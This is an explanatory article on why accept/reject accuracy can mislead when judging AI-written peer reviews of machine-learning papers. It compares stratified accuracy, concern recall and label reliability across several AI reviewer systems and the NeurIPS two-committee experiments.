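# Why accept/reject accuracy can mislead when evaluating AI-written peer reviews

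## What a peer review contains and how AI reviews are scored

Peer review is the system by which researchers judge one another's papers before a conference or journal publishes them. In machine learning, conferences matter most, and the largest now receive tens of thousands of papers a year. Because of that load, several groups have built AI reviewers, which are programs based on large language models that read a paper and write a review of it. A common way to test an AI reviewer is to compare its recommendations with the conference's decisions. The share of papers on which the two agree is the reviewer's accept/reject accuracy. Two AI reviewers can have the same accuracy while raising quite different objections.

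### From submission to decision

For the 2026 round of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, for example, authors upload their papers in late September 2025 with their names removed. Each paper goes to several reviewers and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. In its guide for senior area chairs, ICLR asks for four reviewers per paper and at least three good reviews. The reviewers have about three weeks in October to write their comments and score the paper on soundness, presentation and contribution, plus an overall rating.

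On November 11 the authors see the reviews and can respond with a rebuttal, which may come with new experiments or a revised paper. Reviewers can then change their scores. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) found that 75% of scores in the 2025 round stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. Of the papers whose average rating rose, 56% were accepted, compared with 8% of those whose average stayed the same.

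The area chair then weighs the reviews and the rebuttal, recommends acceptance or rejection, and explains why in a short text called the meta-review. ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* recommend listing each point the reviewers raised, how the authors addressed it, and whether the area chair found the point worth considering. The target length is only 60 words or more, so some meta-reviews may include little of this. More senior organisers settle the borderline cases, and the authors hear the result in January.

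ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions for its 2026 round, with 5,355 acceptances and 8,408 rejections. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers. Withdrawn papers are often a sizeable group in such data, and an evaluator has to decide how to treat them. ICLR accepted 27% of all submissions but 39% of the papers that stayed in until a decision.

Nearly all of this is public. ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the reviews, the authors' replies, the meta-review and the decision, even for rejected papers. But the site shows only the final version of each review, so a score from before the rebuttal disappears unless someone saved it in time, as Kargaran and colleagues did. 2026 was also unusual because, after a leak of reviewers' identities, the organisers reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair.

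### Verdict, concerns and weights

Here is an invented review, much shorter than a real one, of an invented paper.

> The paper proposes a rule for choosing which training examples to keep, and claims that a language model trained on the chosen half does as well as one trained on all the examples.
>
> I recommend rejection.
>
> 1. The authors compare their rule only with random selection. Without a comparison with the two standard selection methods, the experiments cannot support the main claim. This is the reason for my recommendation.
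> 2. Each result comes from a single training run, and the differences are small.
> 3. The paper does not report how long the selection step takes.
> 4. The axis labels in Figure 2 are too small to read. This did not affect my score.

The review's verdict is the recommendation to reject. The review also raises four concerns, each a single criticism of one aspect of the paper. Each concern has a weight, which the reviewer conveys partly through wording and partly by stating what drove the recommendation.

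In its reviewer guide, ICLR tells reviewers to give one or two key reasons for their recommendation and to label any further feedback as intended to help, and not necessarily part of the decision. One of the guide's sample reviews ends with a list of fourteen improvements "that did not impact the score".

Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, records the weight of each concern in two ways. One is severity, rated minor, moderate, major or fatal. The missing comparisons above would be major, the single runs perhaps moderate, and the axis labels minor. The other is a decisive flag, a yes-or-no mark for whether the review presents the concern as a reason to reject. Of these three concerns, only the missing comparisons get the flag.

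Suppose the authors run the two missing comparisons and their rule still performs best. The area chair considers the first concern resolved and accepts the paper. Accept/reject accuracy then counts the review as wrong, although all its concerns were sound and the first one led to a better paper. If the rule does worse instead and the area chair rejects the paper, the review counts as correct, but so would a review that recommended rejection because of the axis labels.

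The authors would much rather have the first of those two reviews, because they can see from its concerns what to fix and from the weight of each concern what to fix first. They can't act on a verdict alone. Jin makes this the starting point for evaluating AI reviews. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reached much the same view outside machine learning in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study in which 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The study points out that two reviews can make the same recommendation without raising any of the same problems.

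### What AI reviewers are, and who uses them

The simplest AI reviewer is a model that gets the paper's text and some instructions in a single prompt and writes the review in one response.

A second design has the model revise its own draft. The best-known example is the reviewer in the AI Scientist, a system that also produces papers. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o one sample review and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another large conference. The model revised its draft over five rounds. The researchers combined five reviews made this way and finally prompted the model to act as area chair.

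Multi-agent systems split the work among several copies of a model with different instructions. In *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025), one agent searches the literature, and then a panel of agents reviews the paper as different characters, including a theorist, an empiricist, a harsh reviewer and a lenient one. Another agent writes the authors' rebuttal. A final agent checks the reviewers' factual claims against the paper and decides whether to accept it.

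Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on past reviews. *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four fine-tuned models alongside prompted and multi-agent ones.

These designs produce different outputs, which matters for scoring. Of the four public systems that Jin compared, only the AI Scientist's reviewer gives an explicit accept or reject decision. For the other three, an evaluator has to infer a verdict from the text.

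The largest official deployment of AI reviewing so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the organisers' report, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) write that the conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions, of which 22,977 entered full review. Kim and colleagues describe those 22,977 as all the main-track submissions. Each paper in full review got one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI system worked through five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance), could run code and search the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in under a day, for less than a dollar each.

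Those reviews contained no score or recommendation, so accept/reject accuracy cannot be calculated for them unless someone infers a verdict from the text. The organisers instead surveyed authors, reviewers and area chairs, and received 5,834 voluntary responses. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points better than the human ones at identifying technical errors, but 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues. AAAI has continued the pilot for its 2027 conference, again without ratings and with humans making every decision.

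Human reviewers also use language models, with or without permission. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total, in which reviewers used a language model after explicitly agreeing not to. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited help if reviewers disclose it and also submit the assessment they wrote themselves.

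AI reviewers are also used in automated research. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a loop in which an AI reviewer grades a paper and guides its next revision. In such a loop, a reviewer with the wrong priorities also misdirects the research.

### Why matching the decision became a common test

Accept/reject decisions are already public on OpenReview, so evaluators can use them as labels without collecting new ones. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026) says this openness has made ICLR a frequent testbed for AI reviewers. Finding out whether a reviewer's concern is correct and important, however, requires someone with the right expertise to read the paper. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on 82 papers.

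It also matters that ICLR publishes its rejections. In the test set that Li and colleagues drew from public records, the ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025 include 147 accepted and 155 rejected. The NeurIPS papers include 375 accepted and 11 rejected, which is too few to learn much about how a reviewer behaves on weak papers.

Accuracy is also attractive because it is a single number. Developers can use it to rank systems, compare it with human accuracy, and report it in an abstract. The table gives the main published results and the score a program would get by rejecting every paper in the same set.

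| Source | Papers | Accuracy | Rejecting everything | Human figure cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, August 2024 | 500 from ICLR 2022 | 70% | 59% | 73% |
| Sahu and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,963 from ICLR 2025 | 81.8% | 55% | 83.9% |
| Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* | 1,000 from ICLR 2017–2024 | 65% | 65% | 73% |
| Yamada and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | 63% | 56% | 73% |

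The 2024 row is history by now, since it rests on GPT-4o, but it set the pattern for what followed. The last two rows come from the newer version of the AI Scientist. (The 55% for Sahu and colleagues follows from the make-up of their sample, which has 893 accepted papers and 1,070 rejected ones, withdrawn papers counting as rejected.)

The figures in the accuracy column are not directly comparable, because the samples differ in how many papers the conference accepted and the human figures measure different things. The 73% comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same submissions and disagreed often enough to cast some doubt on the accept/reject labels themselves. The 83.9% is the average human reviewer's accuracy in the comparison by Sahu and colleagues.

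On the older papers, Yamada and colleagues' AI reviewer was no more accurate than a program that rejects everything. They put more emphasis on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected papers, which gives such a program only 50%. By that measure, their reviewer scored 69% on the older papers and 66% on those from 2025, compared with 66% for humans. Balanced accuracy is a fairer summary, and the result is respectable. UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) summarized it for the public by stating that the reviewer "can accurately predict conference acceptance decisions".

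The accuracy figures also vary widely with the set-up. Sahu and colleagues got 47% to 72% from single agents, depending on the character they assigned. *GUIDE* (2025) reports accuracies of 41%, 43% and 61% from running the AI Scientist's reviewer with three other models on ICLR 2025 papers. A fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, tended to reject every paper, so the researchers replaced it.

The verdict still carries some information about a review's quality. Li and colleagues found that systems that recover more of the weaknesses named by human reviewers also tend to predict ratings better, but the relation is loose. In their test, the small model Qwen3-8B came closer to the human ratings than GPT-5.2 did, with an average error of 1.03 points against 1.14, but it recovered 25% of the weaknesses against GPT-5.2's 42%. Human ratings cluster around 5 and 6, so a model can get close to them by guessing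 in that range. *AppliedScientist*, from September 2026, still reports agreement with the venue's decisions on 650 ICLR papers, though it also has a judge compare the text of the reviews.

### Two meanings of calibration

In AI reviews, calibration means that the number and weight of a reviewer's concerns change with the quality of the paper. The word usually describes stated probabilities, so a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. A strong paper should draw few serious concerns, or none, and a badly flawed one should draw some that the reviewer presents as reasons to reject. Jin calls this property distinguishing power, and argues that a system that raises the same kinds of concerns at the same severity on every paper gives authors little idea of what to work on.

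A reviewer can be well calibrated in one sense but not the other. A program that gives every ICLR 2026 submission a 27% chance of acceptance is perfectly calibrated as a forecaster, because ICLR accepted 27% of them. If it also lists the same ten concerns for every paper and flags three of them as decisive, its calibration in the second sense is very poor. A reviewer could also be excellent in the second sense without ever stating a probability.

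Some papers use "calibrated" in yet another way. Lu and colleagues apply it to results for which they replaced the model's own decision with a cutoff, accepting a paper if its score was at least 6. This lowered the accuracy of their best reviewer from 70% to 66% but raised its balanced accuracy from 60% to 65%. The cutoff changed some of the verdicts but not the text of the reviews.

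## How very different reviewers get the same accuracy

In April 2026 Jin published a pilot study that compares AI reviewers first by verdict and then concern by concern. Three of the set-ups had the same accept/reject accuracy, 50.7%. Yet one raised fewer than half as many concerns per paper as the other two and found far fewer of the flaws that had led the conferences to reject papers.

### Jin's pilot

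Jin used 48 papers on AI safety and alignment: 26 from ICLR 2026, 15 from NeurIPS 2025 and 7 from ICML 2025. The conferences had accepted 24 and rejected 24. Jin chose them from about 2,950 candidates, requiring at least three substantial reviews, a clear decision that the area chair had explained, and at least two specific technical criticisms. The human reviews, rebuttals and meta-reviews yielded 670 official concerns. Area chairs had treated 79 of these as reasons for rejection. These decisive blockers average a little over three per rejected paper.

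If anything, this selection should make the verdicts easier to get right, because it leaves out papers with ambiguous decisions. The AI reviewers also read the final version of each accepted paper, after its authors had a chance to fix the problems the human reviewers raised. For most rejected papers, the AI reviewers read the original submission.

The four systems work quite differently. The simplest, from Liang and colleagues' *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, uses a single prompt and produces reviews that list potential reasons for acceptance and rejection. The AI Scientist's reviewer writes a draft and revises it. OpenAIReview, a tool from the Chicago Human+AI Lab (not from OpenAI), works through the paper in stages and produces a list of detailed comments. MARG (multi-agent review generation) divides the job among several agents.

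Jin ran the first three on Claude Opus, and also ran the Liang prompt and the AI Scientist's reviewer on GPT-4o. MARG ran only on GPT-4o, because on Opus it produced repetitive or truncated reviews. Each of these six configurations reviewed every paper three times. For the systems that state no decision, Jin had a language model infer one.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model and 48 papers is a small sample, so the pilot can't establish which reviewer is best today. It is more useful for showing how the measures behave.

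### Two accuracies in one number

For any set of papers,

accuracy = *a* × (accuracy on accepted papers) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy on rejected papers),

where *a* is the share of the papers that the venue accepted. The two accuracies on the right are the stratified accuracies. In Jin's set *a* is 0.5, so the overall figure lies halfway between them. The Liang prompt on Opus gave the right verdict on 2.8% of accepted papers and 98.6% of rejected ones, and 0.5 × 2.8 + 0.5 × 98.6 = 50.7.

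Any other pair of figures that adds up to 101.4 gives the same accuracy. A reviewer would also score 50.7% if it was right about half the time on both kinds of paper, like a coin toss, or if it accepted nearly everything.

Each configuration reviewed 24 accepted and 24 rejected papers in each of three runs, so it wrote 72 reviews of accepted papers and 72 of rejected ones. The Liang prompt on Opus reached the correct verdict in 2 reviews of accepted papers and 71 of rejected ones. The AI Scientist's reviewer got 6 and 67 right on Opus, and 3 and 70 on GPT-4o. All three configurations therefore got 73 of 144 verdicts right, one more than a program that rejected every paper would get.

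By verdict, then, all three are one review better than a program that doesn't read the papers. Their concerns are another matter:

| | Liang prompt, Opus | AI Scientist, Opus | AI Scientist, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all papers | 50.7% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Accuracy, accepted papers | 2.8% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Concerns per paper | 10.6 | 11.5 | 4.8 |
| Official concerns found, rejected papers | 44% | 44% | 22% |
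| Decisive blockers found | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The gap between 68% and 65% is too small to mean anything with 24 rejected papers. The drop to 37% is much larger, but Jin's 95% intervals still overlap a little. Depending on the run, they span 52% to 77% for the AI Scientist's reviewer on Opus and 19% to 59% on GPT-4o.

The last two columns make the cleanest comparison in the pilot. The two configurations use the same method with different models, and both state their decisions explicitly, so their equal accuracy doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the reviews. But an author whose paper deserved rejection would have learned of roughly two thirds of the decisive problems from one configuration and just over a third from the other.

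### How the mix of papers changes the ranking

Real conferences accept less than half of what they receive. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions, or 24.5%. The last column below shows what each configuration would score at *a* = 0.25 if its accuracy on each kind of paper stayed the same. These scores come from applying the formula to Jin's stratified figures, and Jin does not report them.

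| Configuration | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Overall, half accepted | Overall, a quarter accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARG, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 41.7% | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| Liang prompt, GPT-4o | 63.9% | 51.4% | 57.6% | 54.5% |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 34.7% | 79.2% | 56.9% | 68.1% |
| AI Scientist, Opus | 8.3% | 93.1% | 50.7% | 71.9% |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 4.2% | 97.2% | 50.7% | 74.0% |
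| Liang prompt, Opus | 2.8% | 98.6% | 50.7% | 74.7% |
| Rejecting everything | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The ranking reverses, even though the reviews are the same. MARG falls from first to last, and the Liang prompt on Opus rises from a tie for last place to about 75% accuracy. Rejecting every paper is slightly more accurate, and none of the six configurations beats that baseline.

MARG and the Liang prompt on Opus would tie if the conference accepted about 43% of the papers. This matters because evaluators often have some freedom in choosing *a*. For ICLR 2026, *a* is 0.39 if the evaluator counts only decided papers, which would give the Liang prompt on Opus an accuracy of 61%. If the evaluator counts every other submission as rejected, and the reviewer treats them all alike, *a* falls to 0.27 and the accuracy rises to 73%.

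Chance also affects the ranking on Jin's own set. With 48 papers, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is more than the gap between first and last place. MARG's accuracy on accepted papers also had a standard deviation of 19 points across runs.

### What balanced accuracy fixes

Balanced accuracy is the formula with *a* fixed at 0.5, so it removes the base-rate effect. But Jin's set was already balanced, so the three tied configurations also have a balanced accuracy of 50.7%.

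Accuracy can also be equal for reviewers who tend to make opposite errors. Yamada and colleagues report 66% for both their AI reviewer and the human committees of the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. From the error rates they report, the AI reviewer agreed with 83% of the acceptances and 48% of the rejections among the 2025 papers, while the human committees agreed with 48% of the acceptances and 83% of the rejections. If a conference accepted a quarter of its papers, the AI reviewer would match 57% of its decisions and the human committee 74%.

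Both stratified accuracies are therefore worth reporting, since this takes one extra number and lets readers calculate the overall accuracy for any mix of papers. Even together, they don't show why a reviewer recommended what it did.

### Reject-heavy and accept-heavy reviewers

The three tied configurations recommend rejecting almost every paper, regardless of its quality. Other studies have found the opposite.

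In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) gave six OpenAI models 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and their reviews. Humans had accepted about 67% of the manuscripts. Four of the models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) accepted more than 98%. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about as many as the humans had.

All six did very badly on accuracy, precision and recall, according to the study. This is a bit puzzling for the four that approved nearly everything, since accepting every paper in such a set would match about 67% of the decisions. The study presumably scored them in some stricter way. The result for o3 and GPT-5 is easier to interpret, because a program can accept the right number of papers without accepting the right ones. One that accepted 67% of them at random would agree with the humans only 56% of the time.

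*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models on 676 papers that ICLR had rejected. Although the prompt asked for a critical review, GPT-4o recommended rejecting only 28% of the papers, the highest rate of the eight. The rate was 3% for o1 and under 1% for the smaller of two Llama models.

The same study compared the kinds of weaknesses that the models and the human experts named, such as problems with the validity of the experiments. Although o1's verdicts were far worse than GPT-4o's, it agreed with the experts somewhat more on the kinds of weaknesses (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.39 against 0.35). This is another case in which better verdicts didn't come with better-matched criticism, but the categories are broad, so two reviews could match on them and still make different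 points.

GPT-4o can be a lenient or a harsh reviewer. In the test by Shin and colleagues, it accepted most of the papers that had been rejected, but as the AI Scientist's reviewer in Jin's pilot, it rejected 97% of such papers. The two studies used different papers, but within the pilot, GPT-4o with the Liang prompt rejected only 51% of the same papers. Changing the model also has a large effect. With the Liang prompt, GPT-4o accepted 64% of the accepted papers, while Opus accepted 3%. A reviewer's tendency to accept or reject therefore depends on the combination of prompt and model, and an evaluator can't assume it will stay the same when either is upgraded.

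Inflated scores also make a reviewer lean toward accepting papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) had two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, score 165 ICLR 2026 papers from 1 to 10. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for the clear rejects, 5.4 for the borderline papers and 6.8 for the clear accepts. The models' scores averaged between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

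Qwen2.5-VL then acted as editor, reading pairs of reviews together with the paper and deciding whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average model score of at least 6 had the same accuracy. Because the model scores were so high, this rule accepts nearly every paper. That percentage of the 165 papers is 100, so 60.6% may just be the share of accepted papers in the sample.

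A generous reviewer's scores can still carry some information about quality if they are higher for better papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested newer models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matched topics, a third of them rejected. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both gave the rejected papers a median score of 4 and the accepted ones 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians were 6 and 8, which is the same gap two points higher on the scale.

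If an evaluator counts a score of 6 or more as an acceptance, Gemini accepts at least half of the papers that were actually rejected, so it looks biased toward acceptance. If the cutoff is 8, Gemini rejects at least half of those papers and still accepts at least half of the papers that were actually accepted, even though its written reviews are the same.

One way around the problem is to fix the number of papers a system may accept. *GUIDE* had each system rate 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions, then measured what share of the system's top 30% the conference had accepted. For a random selection, that share would be about 32%. Scoring every paper too high or too low no longer affects a system's result, but this measure still evaluates only the accept/reject decision.

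Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also compared the criticisms in the human and AI reviews. The models more often criticised missing comparisons with baselines (standard existing methods), while human reviewers more often raised computing costs. The models also failed to separate papers that ICLR chose for talks from those it accepted as posters, though the human ratings clearly separated them.

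### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two of Jin's case studies show what the gap between verdict and grounds looks like on a single paper.

Paper D proposes a defence for language models, and the conference rejected it. The area chair had three objections to its content. The core technique was an extension of existing ones, the authors compared it with only a few other defences, and they tested it on only two models. (A fourth blocker was that the reviewers hadn't taken part in the discussion, which no one could discover from the PDF.)

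All three systems that ran on Opus correctly rejected Paper D, so each has 100% accuracy on it. The AI Scientist's reviewer raised all three of the area chair's objections, though two differed somewhat in scope from the area chair's versions. OpenAIReview raised none of them and focused on notation errors. Authors who followed its advice could fix the notation, resubmit, and be rejected again for the same three reasons.

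Paper G presents a benchmark for measuring how well AI systems do AI research. The conference accepted it as a spotlight, a label for accepted papers that deserve extra attention. The Liang prompt on Opus wrongly rejected it, but most of the concerns in its review were ones the human reviewers had also discussed, including whether the benchmark's small, self-contained tasks are representative and whether the paper claims to measure more than it does.

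OpenAIReview correctly accepted Paper G, but none of its six concerns matched an official one. They dealt with things like an input size given as 10¹¹ in one place and 10⁸ in another. If that discrepancy is real, it is worth fixing, but a reader of this review would learn nothing about the human reviewers' doubts about the benchmark's design. OpenAIReview still scores a point for accuracy on this paper, while the Liang prompt does not.

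Jin picked these cases because they are striking, so they don't establish how often this happens. The totals suggest that Paper D is not an isolated case. Across all the rejected papers, OpenAIReview recommended rejection 79% of the time but found only 22% of the decisive blockers, so many of its correct rejections probably had little to do with the area chair's reasons.

### When accuracy is the right measure

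Some tools produce only a decision, with no concerns to examine, so the natural test is accept/reject accuracy, or whether they pick the same papers as the conference. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) describes one such system. It uses a GPT model to compare papers in pairs, ranks them based on those comparisons, and sorts them into accepted and rejected.

For ICLR 2024, the system accepted 41% of the papers that human reviewers had accepted. The researchers consider this roughly on par with the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which one human committee accepted 48% of the papers the other had accepted. But the system also accepted 27% of the papers that human reviewers had rejected, while the error rates that Yamada and colleagues cite put the figure for the human committees at only 17%. The comparison is rough, because the conferences differ and the ICLR figures count withdrawn papers as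 rejected. Still, the ranking system looks less like a human committee when rejected papers are considered too. Even where accuracy is the right measure, it is better to report it separately for accepted and rejected papers.

Another advantage of accuracy is that reviewers can't inflate it by listing more concerns, because each reviewer gives only one verdict per paper. Longer lists can more easily raise the share of official concerns found, since some of the extra concerns are likely to match something a human also mentioned.

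When a system states a decision, measuring accept/reject accuracy also doesn't require one language model to judge another's output. An evaluator can easily score 2,000 papers, which reduces the margin of error from 14 points to about 2. Jin treats verdicts and concerns as complementary evidence.

On the other hand, a system can raise its accuracy by leaning towards whichever decision is more common, as the reject-heavy configurations do when *a* is 0.25. Stratified accuracy shows when this is happening. The Liang prompt on Opus rejected 97% of the accepted papers, which would be a good reason not to let it decide which papers get in.

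Accuracy is much harder to justify as a measure when people are meant to read the review and act on it, as they are with all four systems in the pilot. The Liang prompt on Opus was very poor at accept/reject decisions but found 68% of the decisive blockers, the highest share of the six configurations. MARG had the best accuracy on Jin's set but found 31%. An author who wanted to know what was seriously wrong with a paper would have done better with the Liang prompt, provided they could tell its serious concerns from the lesser ones it also presents as reasons to reject.

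## How reliable the accept and reject labels are

Accept/reject accuracy compares the AI reviewer's verdict with the conference's decision. Either label might change if the paper were reviewed again. NeurIPS has tested this twice for its own decisions by sending the same papers to two committees.

### Two committees, same papers

In 2014 the chairs of the conference picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They split the reviewers randomly into two committees, divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the right expertise, and had each committee review the papers independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that 166 papers went through the whole process and that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%.

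The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They duplicated a random 10% of the submissions and gave each copy its own committee of reviewers and an area chair, without telling either committee about the other copy. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203, or 23%.

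| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Agreement between committees | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| Rejecting everything, scored against each committee | 74.1%, 73.5% | 76.6%, 77.9% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (50.6% in 2021). Rejections were more repeatable. In 2021, each committee accepted only 15% of the papers that the other rejected. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35% of all papers, more than the real committees did, so the decisions carry some information.

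Some of the disagreement is mild. The 2021 area chairs could mark a recommendation as one they wouldn't mind seeing moved up or down. Counting these near misses as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. The organisers also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews for papers with split decisions. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. But in some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper and the other didn't.

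This kind of luck also affects which concerns reviewers raise. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the 2021 reviews into individual claims, and found that the other committee raised only 34% of them.

### What 77% means for an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer that copied one of the 2021 committees perfectly would match the other committee's decisions on 77% of the papers. A program that rejects every paper would do about as well. In 2014 the two would have tied exactly, because Committee 2 agreed with Committee 1 on 123 papers and Committee 1 rejected 123.

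The tie between the committees' agreement and rejecting every paper depends on the acceptance rate. In 2021 the two committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, a little below the 25.6% for the whole conference. The 77% agreement includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which count as agreement because both copies were withdrawn. Without them, the committees agreed on 73.4%, which is presumably the source of the 73% human figure in papers on AI reviewers. Rejecting everything would still tie, scoring 73.0% against one committee and 74.5% against the other.

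At ICLR, which accepts a larger share of the papers it decides on, a second committee would match more of the decisions than rejecting every paper would. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public review scores that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers in the years 2017 to 2025. A second committee would therefore match 75% to 80% of the decisions, compared with 61% for rejecting every paper decided in 2026. Huang's method may slightly underestimate disagreement, since it gave 21.9% for the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, where the actual figure on decided papers was 26.6%.

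An AI reviewer's accuracy could exceed the 77% agreement rate between committees, because a second committee adds its own random errors, while a program could always choose the likelier decision. If a paper has probability *p* of acceptance, two independent committees disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), but the best possible program is wrong only with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. If the average disagreement is 23%, the best possible accuracy is between 77% and about 87%.

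The top of that range applies if every paper has a favoured outcome that occurs 87% of the time. The bottom applies if 46% of the papers are decided by a coin toss and the rest are certain. An extreme version of the second case fits the 2021 counts almost perfectly. In it, both committees reject the same 54% of the papers for sure and toss a coin for each of the others. Each committee would then accept 23% of the papers, the other committee would reject half of those, and no AI reviewer could be more accurate than a program that rejects everything. Some papers are surely close to certain acceptances, so I wouldn't take this case literally, but I can't rule it out from the counts alone.

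MARG's accuracy was 60% in Jin's pilot, where half the papers were accepted, so the fairer comparison is with the human committees' balanced accuracy of 66%. But Jin kept only papers with clear decisions, and a second committee would probably agree on those more often.

### Inferring a verdict from the text

The AI's label has a more basic problem, since four of the six configurations in the pilot state no verdict. For Jin's main results, Claude Sonnet inferred a verdict from each review and was told to choose rejection if the review was ambiguous. That default alone could make an even-handed reviewer look harsh.

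To check the labels, Jin inferred the verdicts in two other ways for the first run of each configuration, 288 reviews in all. In one method, a model judged each review's tone and could answer "ambiguous". In the other, a model sorted the major and fatal concerns by type, such as unfair baselines or claims that go beyond the evidence, and rules then determined the verdict. A review counted as a rejection if it had a fatal concern, or at least two major or fatal concerns of a fundamental type. It counted as an acceptance only if it met neither condition and contained some positive signal.

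Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro each applied both methods to every review, and a person then settled 54 disputed cases. The table shows the percentage of accepted papers whose inferred verdict was also "accept".

| Configuration | Default reject | Tone, Claude Opus | Tone, GPT-5.4 Pro | Rules, Claude Opus | Rules, GPT-5.4 Pro | After human rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang prompt, Opus | 0 | 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
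| Liang prompt, GPT-4o | 62 | 100 | 92 | 46 | 50 | 83 |
| AI Scientist, Opus | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 29 | 29 | 50 | 4 | 12 | 33 |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 58 | 58 | 67 | 8 | 38 | 33 |

With the Liang prompt, switching from Opus to GPT-4o raises this figure by 46 to 96 percentage points, depending on how the reviews are labeled. Both extremes come from Claude Opus labeling the same reviews, once by the rules and once by tone. GPT-4o is the more lenient reviewer in every column, so that finding holds, but the size of the difference depends mostly on the labeling method. Opus with the Liang prompt is also still harsh under the human rulings, although one reading put the figure at 42%.

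After the human rulings, MARG no longer leads and is level with OpenAIReview on accepted papers. Its reviews contain leftover messages between its agents, and the audit flagged all 48 reviews as unreliable for inferring a verdict.

No method is clearly best. In 25 disputed cases with a clear accept or reject answer, the person agreed with the rules 84% of the time and with GPT-5.4 Pro's reading of the tone 28% of the time. But for the Liang prompt on GPT-4o, the final figure of 83% is much closer to the tone readings than to the results from the rules. The rules can also produce wrong labels when the answer is known. The AI Scientist's reviewer on GPT-4o explicitly rejected all 24 accepted papers in this run, but GPT-5.4 Pro labelled about three of those rejections as acceptances when it applied the rules.

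The easiest fix is to ask the system for a verdict. If that isn't possible, an evaluator should choose the inference method before seeing the results and report how much the results change under another method. Jin's concern-level measures avoid this problem because they group papers by the conference's decision, though the decisive flags require a separate inference.

### Running the same reviewer again

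Jin used the intraclass correlation to measure stability across the three runs of each configuration. This is roughly the share of the variation in a result that comes from differences between papers rather than between runs. It is 1 if every paper gets the same result each time, and around 0 if the runs agree no more than they would by chance. Concern recall, the share of official concerns that the AI review also raises, is usually more stable than the verdict.

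| Configuration | Verdict, all papers | Recall, all papers | Verdict, accepted papers | Recall, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, Opus | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Liang prompt, Opus | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Liang prompt, GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| OpenAIReview, Opus | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| AI Scientist, GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 | −0.14 |

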